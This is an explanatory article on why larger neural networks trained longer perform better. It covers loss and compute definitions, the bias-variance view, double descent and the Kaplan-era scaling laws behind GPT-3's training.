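# Why larger neural networks trained for longer perform better, and why that drives ever larger training runs

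## Capacity, training time, loss and compute: what the terms mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs examples through it and changes these numbers slightly each time to bring the network's outputs closer to the right ones. Networks generally predict better when they have more adjustable numbers and train for longer on more data. The improvement is regular enough that researchers can forecast a large network's performance from experiments on small ones. The curves that describe this improvement, called scaling laws, are one reason developers keep undertaking larger training runs.

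Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are often whole words but can be parts of words or punctuation marks. It takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and predicts again.

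### How training adjusts the parameters

The network does its calculations in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total on, often after replacing a negative total with zero. The adjustable weights and constants are the network's *parameters*, and their count, N, is the usual measure of its capacity.

For the transformer, the standard design of language model, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule of thumb: N is about 12 × the number of layers × the square of the width, where the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. GPT-3, the model that OpenAI's Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) present in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. That comes to about 174 billion parameters. The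 tables that convert tokens and their positions into numbers add a little more, hence the usual figure of 175 billion. (Kaplan and colleagues leave these tables out of N, because the trend is cleaner without them.)

Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. The correct answer for each prediction is the next token in the training text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens that receives the words "The quick brown fox". The text continues with "jumps", so training should raise the probability of "jumps" and lower the combined probability of the other 31,999 tokens. Because nobody has to label the text, developers can train on trillions of tokens.

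A single number, the *loss*, measures how far the predictions are from the text. Calculus then gives, for each parameter, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. *Gradient descent* moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope

If the slope for one parameter is 2 and the learning rate is 0.00006, the rate Brown and colleagues chose for GPT-3, the parameter falls by 0.00012. (GPT-3's training used Adam, a variant that rescales each step according to the recent size of the slopes.) *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) describes these updates as movement through a landscape in which each location is one setting of all the parameters and the height is the loss. The steps have to be small because a slope is only reliable close to the point where the program calculated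 it.

For each update step, the program calculates the slopes from a small part of the data, called a batch (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*), because using the whole dataset would be far too slow. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in batches that grew to 3.2 million tokens, so it took more than 93,750 steps. In the scaling literature, *training time* usually means the number of steps or the number of tokens (D).

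### Loss, perplexity and accuracy

The penalty for one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 1 earns a penalty of zero, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss is the average penalty over many tokens; its full name is cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model reads "The quick brown fox" and the text goes on "jumps over the":

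| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| jumps | 0.125 | 2.079 |
| over | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | **1.386** |

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.386 = 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. One divided by the perplexity is 0.25, which is the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens (the cube root of the three probabilities multiplied together). A model that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000 and a loss of about 10.4.

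Loss figures are comparable only between models that divide text into tokens the same way. A model with longer tokens makes fewer and harder predictions on the same passage. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure that avoids this problem, called bits per byte. It is the total penalty, in base-2 logarithms, divided by the length of the text in bytes. In the example, the penalties of 3, 2 and 1 bits add up to 6 bits, and the three words with their spaces take up 15 bytes, so the result is 0.4 bits per byte.

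Researchers measure the loss on *held-out data*, text that they set aside and never use for updates, because a network can lower its loss on the training text by memorizing it. Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million of their 23 billion tokens. Keeping held-out text separate from training text is hard when the training text comes from much of the web. Brown and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents to protect their held-out set, but a bug left some test material in GPT-3's training data. Retraining would have cost too much. They dropped several language-modeling tests from the paper because the training data contained almost all of the tests' text.

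*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. It can stay the same while a model improves. Suppose a model always gives its most probable answer, and on one question it gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.45 throughout training. As the probability of the right answer climbs from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 0.4, the penalty falls from 4.6 to 2.3 to 0.9, but accuracy on that question stays at zero because the wrong answer is still the most probable. When the probability of the right answer reaches 0.5, accuracy jumps to 100%, although this last increase in probability is smaller than the one before it.

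Researchers track loss mainly because it registers small improvements on every token and needs no test questions. But it weights every token equally, so a predictable "the" counts as much as the one digit that makes a sum correct. No fixed formula converts loss into accuracy, either. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.00, equivalent to an average probability of one third, yet it predicted the right word 76.2% of the time.

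### Training compute and duration

*Training compute*, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. For language models there is a convenient approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction, takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works from the loss back through the layers to find the slopes, takes about twice as many, four, because it computes slopes for both the parameters and the intermediate results that link one layer to the next.

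For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10^23 because they use a more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. The formula ignores attention, which a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues estimate that attention typically accounts for less than 10% of the total in the models they compare.

In this formula, D is the number of tokens processed, so text used twice counts twice. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) therefore multiplies the number of unique tokens by the number of passes through them. GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the largest source, a filtered collection of web pages. N should include only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in some models is only part of the total. T5, a Google model, uses half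 its parameters for each token, so Brown and colleagues halve its compute estimate.

In the scaling literature, "training for longer" means training for more steps or on more tokens. The number of days a run takes does not appear in the formula and depends on the hardware. A machine that sustains 10^15 operations per second (one petaflop per second) performs 8.64 × 10^19 in a day, and would need about 3,650 days, or ten years, to train GPT-3. A cluster a hundred times as fast would need a little over five weeks. The parameters, tokens, compute and expected loss would be the same in both cases.

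Adding chips shortens a run only up to a point, because each update starts from the result of the previous one. Developers can use more chips by enlarging the batches, but Kaplan and colleagues find that beyond a critical batch size, enlarging them further saves few steps. Pretraining a large commercial model can still take months, according to van Duijn and colleagues.

### Power laws and irreducible loss

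In a *power law*, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted one to the loss of models with ample data:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Each tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. Their formula gives these values:

| Parameters (N) | Logarithm of N (base 10) | Loss | Logarithm of loss (base 10) |
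|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 | 4.02 | 0.604 |
| 10 million | 7 | 3.37 | 0.528 |
| 100 million | 8 | 2.83 | 0.452 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 2.38 | 0.376 |

On ordinary axes, these points form a curve that drops steeply and then levels off. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, they lie on a straight line, because the last column falls by exactly 0.076 per row. The steepness of that line is the exponent in the formula. A straight line is easy to extend, so results from small models can be used to forecast the loss of larger ones. The line can also make progress look easier than it is, because with this exponent, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

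The line must eventually flatten because text is partly unpredictable. The loss that comes from this unpredictability is called the *irreducible loss*. If a text records the toss of a fair coin, the best possible model gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each and has a loss of 0.69 on the result, however many parameters it has. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data, but they noted that it had to come eventually for this reason.

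Later formulas add the irreducible loss as a separate term. Van Duijn and colleagues reproduce one in which a model with N parameters and unlimited data has a loss of 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34. The second term, the removable part, shrinks by 54% with every tenfold increase in N. The total loss falls more slowly because the 1.69 stays fixed. It drops by 17%, from 2.46 to 2.04, between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, then by 9% and 5% over the next two tenfold increases. On logarithmic axes, the total loss is a curve that flattens toward 1.69, and the removable part alone is a straight line.

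Researchers estimate that floor by fitting the curve, and it depends on the text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* estimates a floor of 1.84 for FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and 1.69 for FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered version. The word "law" deserves some caution in general. Lavie and colleagues point out that the exponents can change with how developers prepare the data, and that even the formula's shape may partly reflect how researchers chose to fit it.

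### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Everything so far describes *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict existing text. A pretrained model can continue a document but is not yet a good assistant. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers, still with the next-token loss, before starting *reinforcement learning*, the other main stage.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. For mathematics or programming, an automatic checker can give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Where no such check exists, developers train a second model on people's preferences between answers and use its scores as the reward. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make answers with high rewards more probable. In one common method, the model answers the same question several times and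 each attempt is scored relative to the others.

In pretraining, every token provides a correction, whereas in reinforcement learning a long answer may receive only one reward. The model must also generate its own training material, which takes roughly 2 × N operations per token before any update. The formula C ≈ 6ND leaves out this computation. Developers judge progress by the reward or by the share of tasks the model completes, so a curve of pretraining loss does not directly measure what reinforcement learning adds.

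## Up to 2019: why large networks were expected to overfit, and why they did not

For decades, the standard advice in statistics was to keep models small, because large models can memorize their training examples. A model *generalizes* if it does about as well on new examples as on its training examples. It *overfits* if it does much worse on the new ones, usually because it has learned chance details of the training examples along with the real pattern.

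### The U-shaped curve

If ten measurements lie along a straight line, apart from small random errors, then a straight line, which has two parameters, will miss most of them slightly but predict an eleventh well. A polynomial with ten parameters can pass through all ten points exactly, but it may swing up and down between them and predict the eleventh badly. If the true pattern is a curve, a straight line cannot follow it and does badly on both old and new points, which is called *underfitting*.

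Statisticians describe the two dangers as bias and variance. For squared errors, the expected error on a new example is a sum:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

The bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over many possible training samples. The variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to another, and the noise is the unpredictable part of the data. A larger model can fit more patterns, which lowers the bias, but its predictions also depend more on the chance details of its sample, which raises the variance. The *test error*, the error on held-out examples, should therefore fall and then rise as models grow. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook's conclusion that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly".

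The same reasoning applied to training time. A network that trains for too long has time to fit individual examples, so developers watched the error on held-out data and stopped training when it no longer improved. This is *early stopping*, one of several precautions called *regularization*. Others include weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, dropout, which switches off random units during training, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the examples, such as cropped images.

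The advice was stronger than the mathematics behind it justified. In statistical learning theory, the capacity of a family of models is roughly how flexibly it can fit any possible sample. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the central theorem. If the capacity is finite, then with enough data the training error is a reliable guide to the error on new data, whatever the source of the data. If the capacity is infinite, there is no such guarantee, but the models may still do well on new data, because the theorem concerns the worst case. Capacity is also not the same as the number of parameters. For example, the family of curves sin(αx) has infinite capacity but only one parameter, α.

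### More text in 2001, a larger network in 2012

Around 2000, researchers usually compared language-processing methods on collections of a million words or fewer. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained four simple methods on up to a billion words to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". The task needed no human labeling, because edited text already contains the right word. They tested the methods on a million words from the Wall Street Journal that they had kept out of training, and averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words.

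Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in text. Increasing the text from a million words to a billion cut the error rate for choosing between "then" and "than" from 3.8% to 1.2%, and between "among" and "between" from 18.2% to 9.8%. Combining three of the methods by vote improved accuracy on small collections but slightly reduced it on the largest. Banko and Brill concluded that the field should put more effort into building larger collections and less into comparing methods on small ones. They tested only one narrow task, and classical theory also predicts that more data helps, so the result mainly undermined the habit of ranking methods on small samples.

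The evidence on model size came from image classification. In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network, now usually called AlexNet, with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, or 50 parameters per image. In the 2012 contest, a version of it left the right category out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of images (its top-5 error), against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network clearly performed well despite its size. But it was trained with dropout, weight decay and data augmentation, and these precautions may have limited overfitting.

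### Networks that memorized random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that explanation on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories such as cats and trucks. They replaced the labels of all 50,000 training images with random ones and left the networks and the training settings unchanged. There was now nothing to learn, so a network could only succeed on the training images by memorizing them. These are the results without weight decay or data augmentation:

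| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of Inception, a Google design | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small version of AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

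Guessing would get 10% of the labels right. Memorizing the random labels took only a little longer than learning the true ones. The networks also memorized labels for images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a full-sized Inception network memorized 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

So these networks could memorize all their training data, yet they still generalized when trained on the true labels. The classical account has difficulty explaining this, because a measure of capacity that depends only on the network's design and the images has the same value for both sets of labels. Such a measure cannot explain why the same network generalizes with one set and fails with the other.

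Regularization could not explain the networks' ability to generalize either. Using both forms of it raised the Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75% to 89.05%. It mattered more on ImageNet, where removing all regularization cut test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%. But random guessing would score 0.1% there, so the network kept most of its ability to generalize. The number of parameters did not determine test accuracy, since the plain network in the table had the most parameters and the lowest accuracy.

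Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can memorize any labels for n examples, where d is the number of inputs per example. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colors, that is 102,352 weights. Each network in the table has more than ten times as many.

### Double descent as the model grows

Belkin and colleagues proposed that the U-shaped curve was only the left half of the picture. The *interpolation threshold* is the size at which a model can just fit every training example. As a model grows past it, the test error goes through three stages:

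1. Well below the threshold, extra parameters let the model capture more of the real pattern. Training error and test error both fall.
2. Near the threshold, the test error rises. The model has barely enough freedom to fit all the examples, including any faulty ones, so there is effectively only one way to do it. Bending to fit a single wrong label can spoil the predictions elsewhere.
3. Beyond the threshold, many settings of the parameters fit all the examples. The training error stays at zero and the test error falls again, often below its first minimum.

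Their clearest experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The model was a two-layer network whose first layer stayed fixed at random values, so only the second layer's weights needed fitting. When several solutions fitted the data, they took the one with the smallest *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With 10,000 random features (the outputs of the first layer), one per example, the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, its accuracy improved sharply and passed the best result from models with fewer than 10,000.

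Ordinary two-layer networks gave a similar curve. When they were trained on 4,000 digits, the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of example and category. A network that size has only about 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, showed the pattern too. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites earlier work on the peak in simple linear learners, going back to 1989. Belkin and colleagues suggest that people had overlooked the peak because it is narrow and early stopping hides it.

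Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the effect in modern networks. They trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, from very narrow ones up to the usual width, for 4,000 passes through the data. In some runs they mislabelled up to 20% of the training images. Test error peaked where the networks could just fit the training set, although on CIFAR-10 with correct labels it only plateaued. The plateau grew into a peak as they added wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, test error peaked even with correct labels. It also peaked for small transformers that translated between languages.

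Anything that made the training set harder to fit, such as data augmentation or more examples, moved the peak toward larger models. Averaging several networks helped a lot near the peak, which supports the idea that each network there fits the noise differently.

### Double descent as training continues

A network also fits its examples better as it trains. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. This number depends on training time as well as network size. They conjecture that raising it lowers the test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may raise the test error when the two numbers are about equal. They have no formula for how close the numbers must be for this to happen.

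If this is right, a single large network should pass through the dangerous range during training. To check, they kept the size fixed and followed the test error of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with 20% wrong labels, over as many as 4,000 passes:

| Size of network | Fit to the training set | Test error as training continues |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Never close to complete | Keeps falling |
| Medium | Just about complete at the end | Falls, then rises |
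| Large | Complete well before the end | Falls, rises, then falls again |

Early stopping is right for the medium network but can be a mistake for a large one. In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the large network's error was lower at the end of training than at its first minimum.

The evidence for a second descent during training is narrower than the evidence for one as model size grows. Nakkiran and colleagues did not find one in any of the settings they tested with correct labels. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reproduced the effect, again with 20% wrong labels, and only in networks large enough to fit the training set.

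### Why extra parameters can help

All the models beyond the threshold fit the training data perfectly, so their fit to that data cannot explain why the larger ones predict better. The usual explanation is that training favors some solutions over others. Researchers call this the *implicit bias* of training because nobody designed it.

A linear model with one training example shows how it arises. The example's two features have values 1 and 2, and the right answer is 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−5, 5). In a linear model, each gradient step changes the weights in proportion to the features. Training that starts from (0, 0) can therefore only reach weights in the ratio 1 to 2, and it ends at (1, 2). This is the solution with the smallest norm, 2.24, compared with 5 for (5, 0) and 7.07 for (−5, 5).

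If we now add a third feature with the value 2, training ends at about (0.56, 1.11, 1.11), which has a norm of 1.67. The extra parameter allows a perfect fit with a smaller norm, and training reaches that fit.

In the models that Belkin and colleagues studied, a smaller norm means a smoother function. They fitted ten points with 40 random features and then with 4,000. The norm, adjusted for the number of features, fell from about 695 to 159, and the curve between the points became visibly smoother. If the true pattern is smooth, the larger model will predict new points better. Something similar may happen in deep networks. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured the complexity of the functions that networks learned from CIFAR-10 and found that bigger networks' functions are not necessarily more complex on unseen images.

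### Proofs for linear models, conjecture for deep networks

For linear models with at least as many parameters as examples, Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Whether that fit predicts well is a separate question. Belkin and colleagues prove a partial answer for data without noise. If the true function belongs to a certain family of smooth functions, then with high probability any function in the family that fits all n examples satisfies

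largest error < A × e^(−B × (n / log n)^(1/d)) × (norm of the true function + norm of the fitted function)

where A and B are constants and d is the number of inputs. A smaller norm gives a tighter limit on the error, which is a reason to prefer it. The limit hardly improves with more data when d is large, however. For 10,000 MNIST digits, with 784 pixels each, (n / log n)^(1/d) is only 1.009.

Noise is covered by a theorem of Hastie and colleagues, which *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) restates. It concerns linear regression on random, unrelated features, with γ parameters per example. When γ is above 1 and both numbers are very large, the smallest-norm fit has an error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of

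S × (1 − 1/γ) + σ² / (γ − 1)

S is the strength of the true pattern (the sum of its squared weights) and σ² is the variance of the noise. If both are 1, the error is 10.1 at γ = 1.1, 1.5 at γ = 2 and 1.01 at γ = 10. The second term produces the peak and shrinks as parameters are added. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1, so in this example the second descent only brings the error back to about that level. Proving that the peak subsides therefore doesn't prove that bigger models are better. For a bigger model to be better, its extra parameters have to capture something real that the smaller model missed.

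For deep networks, it is still conjecture that training generally finds simple solutions and that simple solutions are the ones that generalize. Even in linear models, Zhang and colleagues found that a simpler solution, as measured by its norm, did not always generalize better. Preprocessing the MNIST images halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) calls finding the right measure of simplicity a challenging puzzle.

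Researchers disagree about how much remains unexplained. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that double descent is understandable and not unique to deep learning. It shows double descent in both a linear model and a ResNet-18, and attributes the second descent to larger models finding solutions that are easier to compress. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling these solutions "simple" does not explain why they predict well. Simplicity depends on the language of description, and they know of no theorem that links an individual model's simplicity to generalization without assumptions about the data. Some mathematical guarantees of generalization for compressible networks are informative, but only when the data suit a compressible model.

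The random-label experiment supports their point, since whatever preference training has for simple solutions did not help once the labels had no pattern. Photographs and language have a lot of structure, so the assumption is plausible for them. But it is an assumption about the world, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) still describes networks as generalizing better than classical theory can guarantee or explain.

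### Where noise, small datasets and repetition still do harm

Near the threshold, adding training data can make a model worse. Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation models on 4,000 and on 18,000 sentence pairs. The larger set gave better results for most model sizes, but it moved the peak in test error toward larger models, so some models that had been past the peak were now at it and did worse. Reducing the data can also cause problems, however. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that shrinking the training set tended to produce double descent on an arithmetic task.

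Repetition matters because a network needs many passes through the same examples to memorize them. In Zhang and colleagues' unregularized ImageNet run, test accuracy peaked at 63.2% and had slipped to 59.8% by the end of training. Nakkiran and colleagues' large networks got worse for a stretch before they recovered, and a developer with a limited budget might have to stop in the middle of that stretch. (Later work measured how many times a language model can usefully reread its text.)

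Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. They suggest that regularization, including early stopping, may remove it. The amount of data is probably another reason. Belkin and colleagues estimate that the number of parameters needed to fit a dataset perfectly is about the number of examples multiplied by the number of categories, or a billion for ImageNet. The estimate is rough, since Zhang and colleagues' Inception network fitted 99.5% of ImageNet's labels with far fewer. Still, GPT-3 had fewer parameters than training tokens, each token was one of tens of thousands of possibilities, and the model saw much of its text only once. Such a model is probably well below the size at which the double descent peak occurs. In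 that range, a larger network does better for the classical reason that the smaller one underfits.

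## 2017 to 2020: loss measured as a power law, and the training of GPT-3

By 2017, experiments had shown that large networks could generalize, but developers had no reliable way to forecast how much adding data or parameters would help. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured the effect of data in several fields. A group at OpenAI then measured the effects of parameters, data and compute together for language models.

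### Four fields and one kind of curve

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested machine translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they shuffled a large training set, cut it into portions, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the network size that worked best with each portion. The experiments took about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most neural network training.

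In every field, the error followed a power law in the amount of data over a wide range. The exponents differed a great deal:

| Field | What they measured | Exponent | Reduction from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, word by word | Loss | 0.066 to 0.070 | 14% to 15% |
| Language, character by character | Loss | 0.094 | 19% |
| Translation | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | 0.296 to 0.299 | about 50% |
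| Image classification | Share of images wrong | 0.309 | 51% |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would mean reductions of 68% or 90%. The measured curves were much shallower, especially for language, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why. (Explanations came later.)

Changing a network's design moved the curve up or down but hardly affected its steepness. A word-level model did about 1.5% worse with four layers than with two, yet both versions improved by the same percentage with more data. Their curves are parallel lines on logarithmic axes, so the design that does better on a moderate dataset should also do better on a large one. Banko and Brill's word-choice experiments had cast doubt on rankings from small samples. These results reduce that doubt, but the dataset must still be large enough for the power law to apply.

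A graph of error against the amount of training data is a *learning curve*. Hestness and colleagues divide it into three regions:

1. With very little data, the network does no better than guessing. On ImageNet this lasted until there were about 25 images per category.
2. In the power-law region, each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage.
3. Eventually the error levels off, because the data are partly unpredictable and some labels are wrong.

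They reached the third region only on toy problems. But a network of fixed size can stop improving much sooner, because it runs out of capacity. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Data and parameters therefore had to grow together. For the word models, the best number of parameters grew in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 0.69, so ten times the data needed about five times the parameters.

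### Separate laws for parameters, data and compute

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) predicted the error from network size and data size together. Kaplan and colleagues soon found very similar results for language models at a much larger scale, as the follow-up *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes.

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages linked on Reddit that other users had upvoted. A standard run took 250,000 steps with about 524,000 tokens in each batch, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the full dataset.

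Alongside the law for parameters described earlier, they fitted laws for data and compute. Each law assumes that the other factors are not holding the model back:

| Limiting factor | Fitted law | Effect of ten times as much | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16% lower loss | about 9,000 times |
| Data | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20% lower loss | about 1,500 times |
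| Compute | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 11% lower loss | about 1 million times |

In the law for compute, C is measured in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The law gives the loss of the best model for each compute budget and includes a correction for batch size. Without the correction, the exponent was 0.057.

The trend for parameters held as the parameter count varied by a factor of about a million. It also held for text unlike the training data. The loss on Wikipedia and books was higher than the loss on web pages by a roughly constant amount, so it fell as the loss on web pages fell.

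A joint formula covers cases in which both parameters and data are limited:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

The fitted constants are N_c = 6.4 × 10^13, D_c = 1.8 × 10^13, α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103 (slightly different from the separate fits). With unlimited data the second term vanishes, which leaves a law for parameters alone. With unlimited parameters the first term vanishes, which leaves a law for data. In between, the formula gives these losses:

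| Parameters | Loss with 1 billion tokens | Loss with 22 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| 100 million | 2.96 | 2.77 |
| 1 billion | 2.79 | 2.37 |

Going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the loss by more than 14% with the larger dataset but by less than 6% with the smaller one. The extra text hardly helps the smallest model. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of extra parameters faded when data ran short, and there was no double descent.

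According to Kaplan and colleagues' fit, a model with eight times the parameters needs only about five times the data to avoid a penalty from overfitting. Hestness and colleagues' exponent for word models implies that data must grow faster than parameters. Kaplan's group noted the disagreement but did not resolve it. The two groups had used different kinds of network and different precautions against overfitting.

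The shape of the transformer mattered much less than its size. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. By the law for parameters, though, closing a 3% gap would take a model nearly 1.5 times as large. The type of network mattered too. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

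### Larger models learn more from each token

A larger model reaches any given loss after fewer steps, and so after reading less text. For training with ample data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

where S is the number of update steps with very large batches. The first term is the loss the model would reach if it trained forever. The second is what it still has to gain from further training. For a model with 100 million parameters, the first term is 2.80. The formula gives the following comparison with a model ten times as large:

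| Target loss | Steps, 100 million parameters | Steps, 1 billion parameters | Compute for the larger model, relative to the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 17,800 | 3,700 | 2.1 times |
| 2.90 | 45,100 | 4,600 | about equal |
| 2.85 | 116,700 | 5,200 | 0.44 times |

Each step costs the larger model ten times as much. For a modest target, the smaller model is cheaper. But as the smaller model approaches its limit, its progress becomes so slow that the larger one gets there with less compute. (The fit is poor very early in training, so the step counts are rough.)

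The same formula gives the best point to stop training. For a fixed amount of compute, a model with 1% more parameters must train for about 1% fewer steps. The extra parameters reduce the first term by 0.077%, and the missing steps raise the second term by 0.76%. These effects cancel when the second term is about a tenth of the first, so training should stop when the loss is still about 10% above the limit for that model size.

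Developers usually trained much closer to the limit, perhaps to within 2% of it. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that stopping at 10% would reach the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters, about an eighth of the steps and 65% less compute. Their advice for a growing budget was to spend most of it on size:

- The number of parameters should grow as C^0.73, or about 5.4 times for ten times the compute.
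- The number of tokens should grow as C^0.27, or about 1.9 times.
- Nearly all the extra tokens should go into larger batches, so the number of steps hardly changes.

Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the advice to favor larger models over more text seems to contradict the separate laws, in which ten times the data helps more than ten times the parameters. But the law for data comes from training one large model repeatedly on limited text, and doesn't show how to reach a given loss with the least compute. The advice is based on larger models needing fewer tokens to reach that loss. Later experiments corrected it in favor of smaller models and more text.

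Kaplan and colleagues saw that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. If data grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute, then under the law for data the loss can fall only roughly as C^−0.03. The law for compute predicts a faster fall, as C^−0.05, so it must eventually predict a lower loss than is possible with that much data. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

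### What ten times the compute buys

Suppose a model has a loss of 3. Ignoring irreducible loss, the law for compute gives:

| Compute | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 10 times | 2.67 | 14.5 |
| 100 times | 2.38 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 times | 2.12 | 8.4 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.50 | 4.5 |

Each tenfold increase in compute requires adding ten times as much as the one before and reduces the loss by less. Forethought's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) restates the law with accuracy defined as 1 divided by the loss. The compute needed then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling the accuracy takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The essay calls this scaling poor but predictable.

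Even so, there were reasons to think the reductions were worth pursuing. One was that loss is a poor guide to usefulness. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that a small fall in loss might hide a new ability, just as an economy's smooth overall growth doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. They also imagined adding random tokens to every passage. This would raise the loss by an amount that no model could remove, so the same progress would be a smaller percentage of the total loss, although the model had learned just as much.

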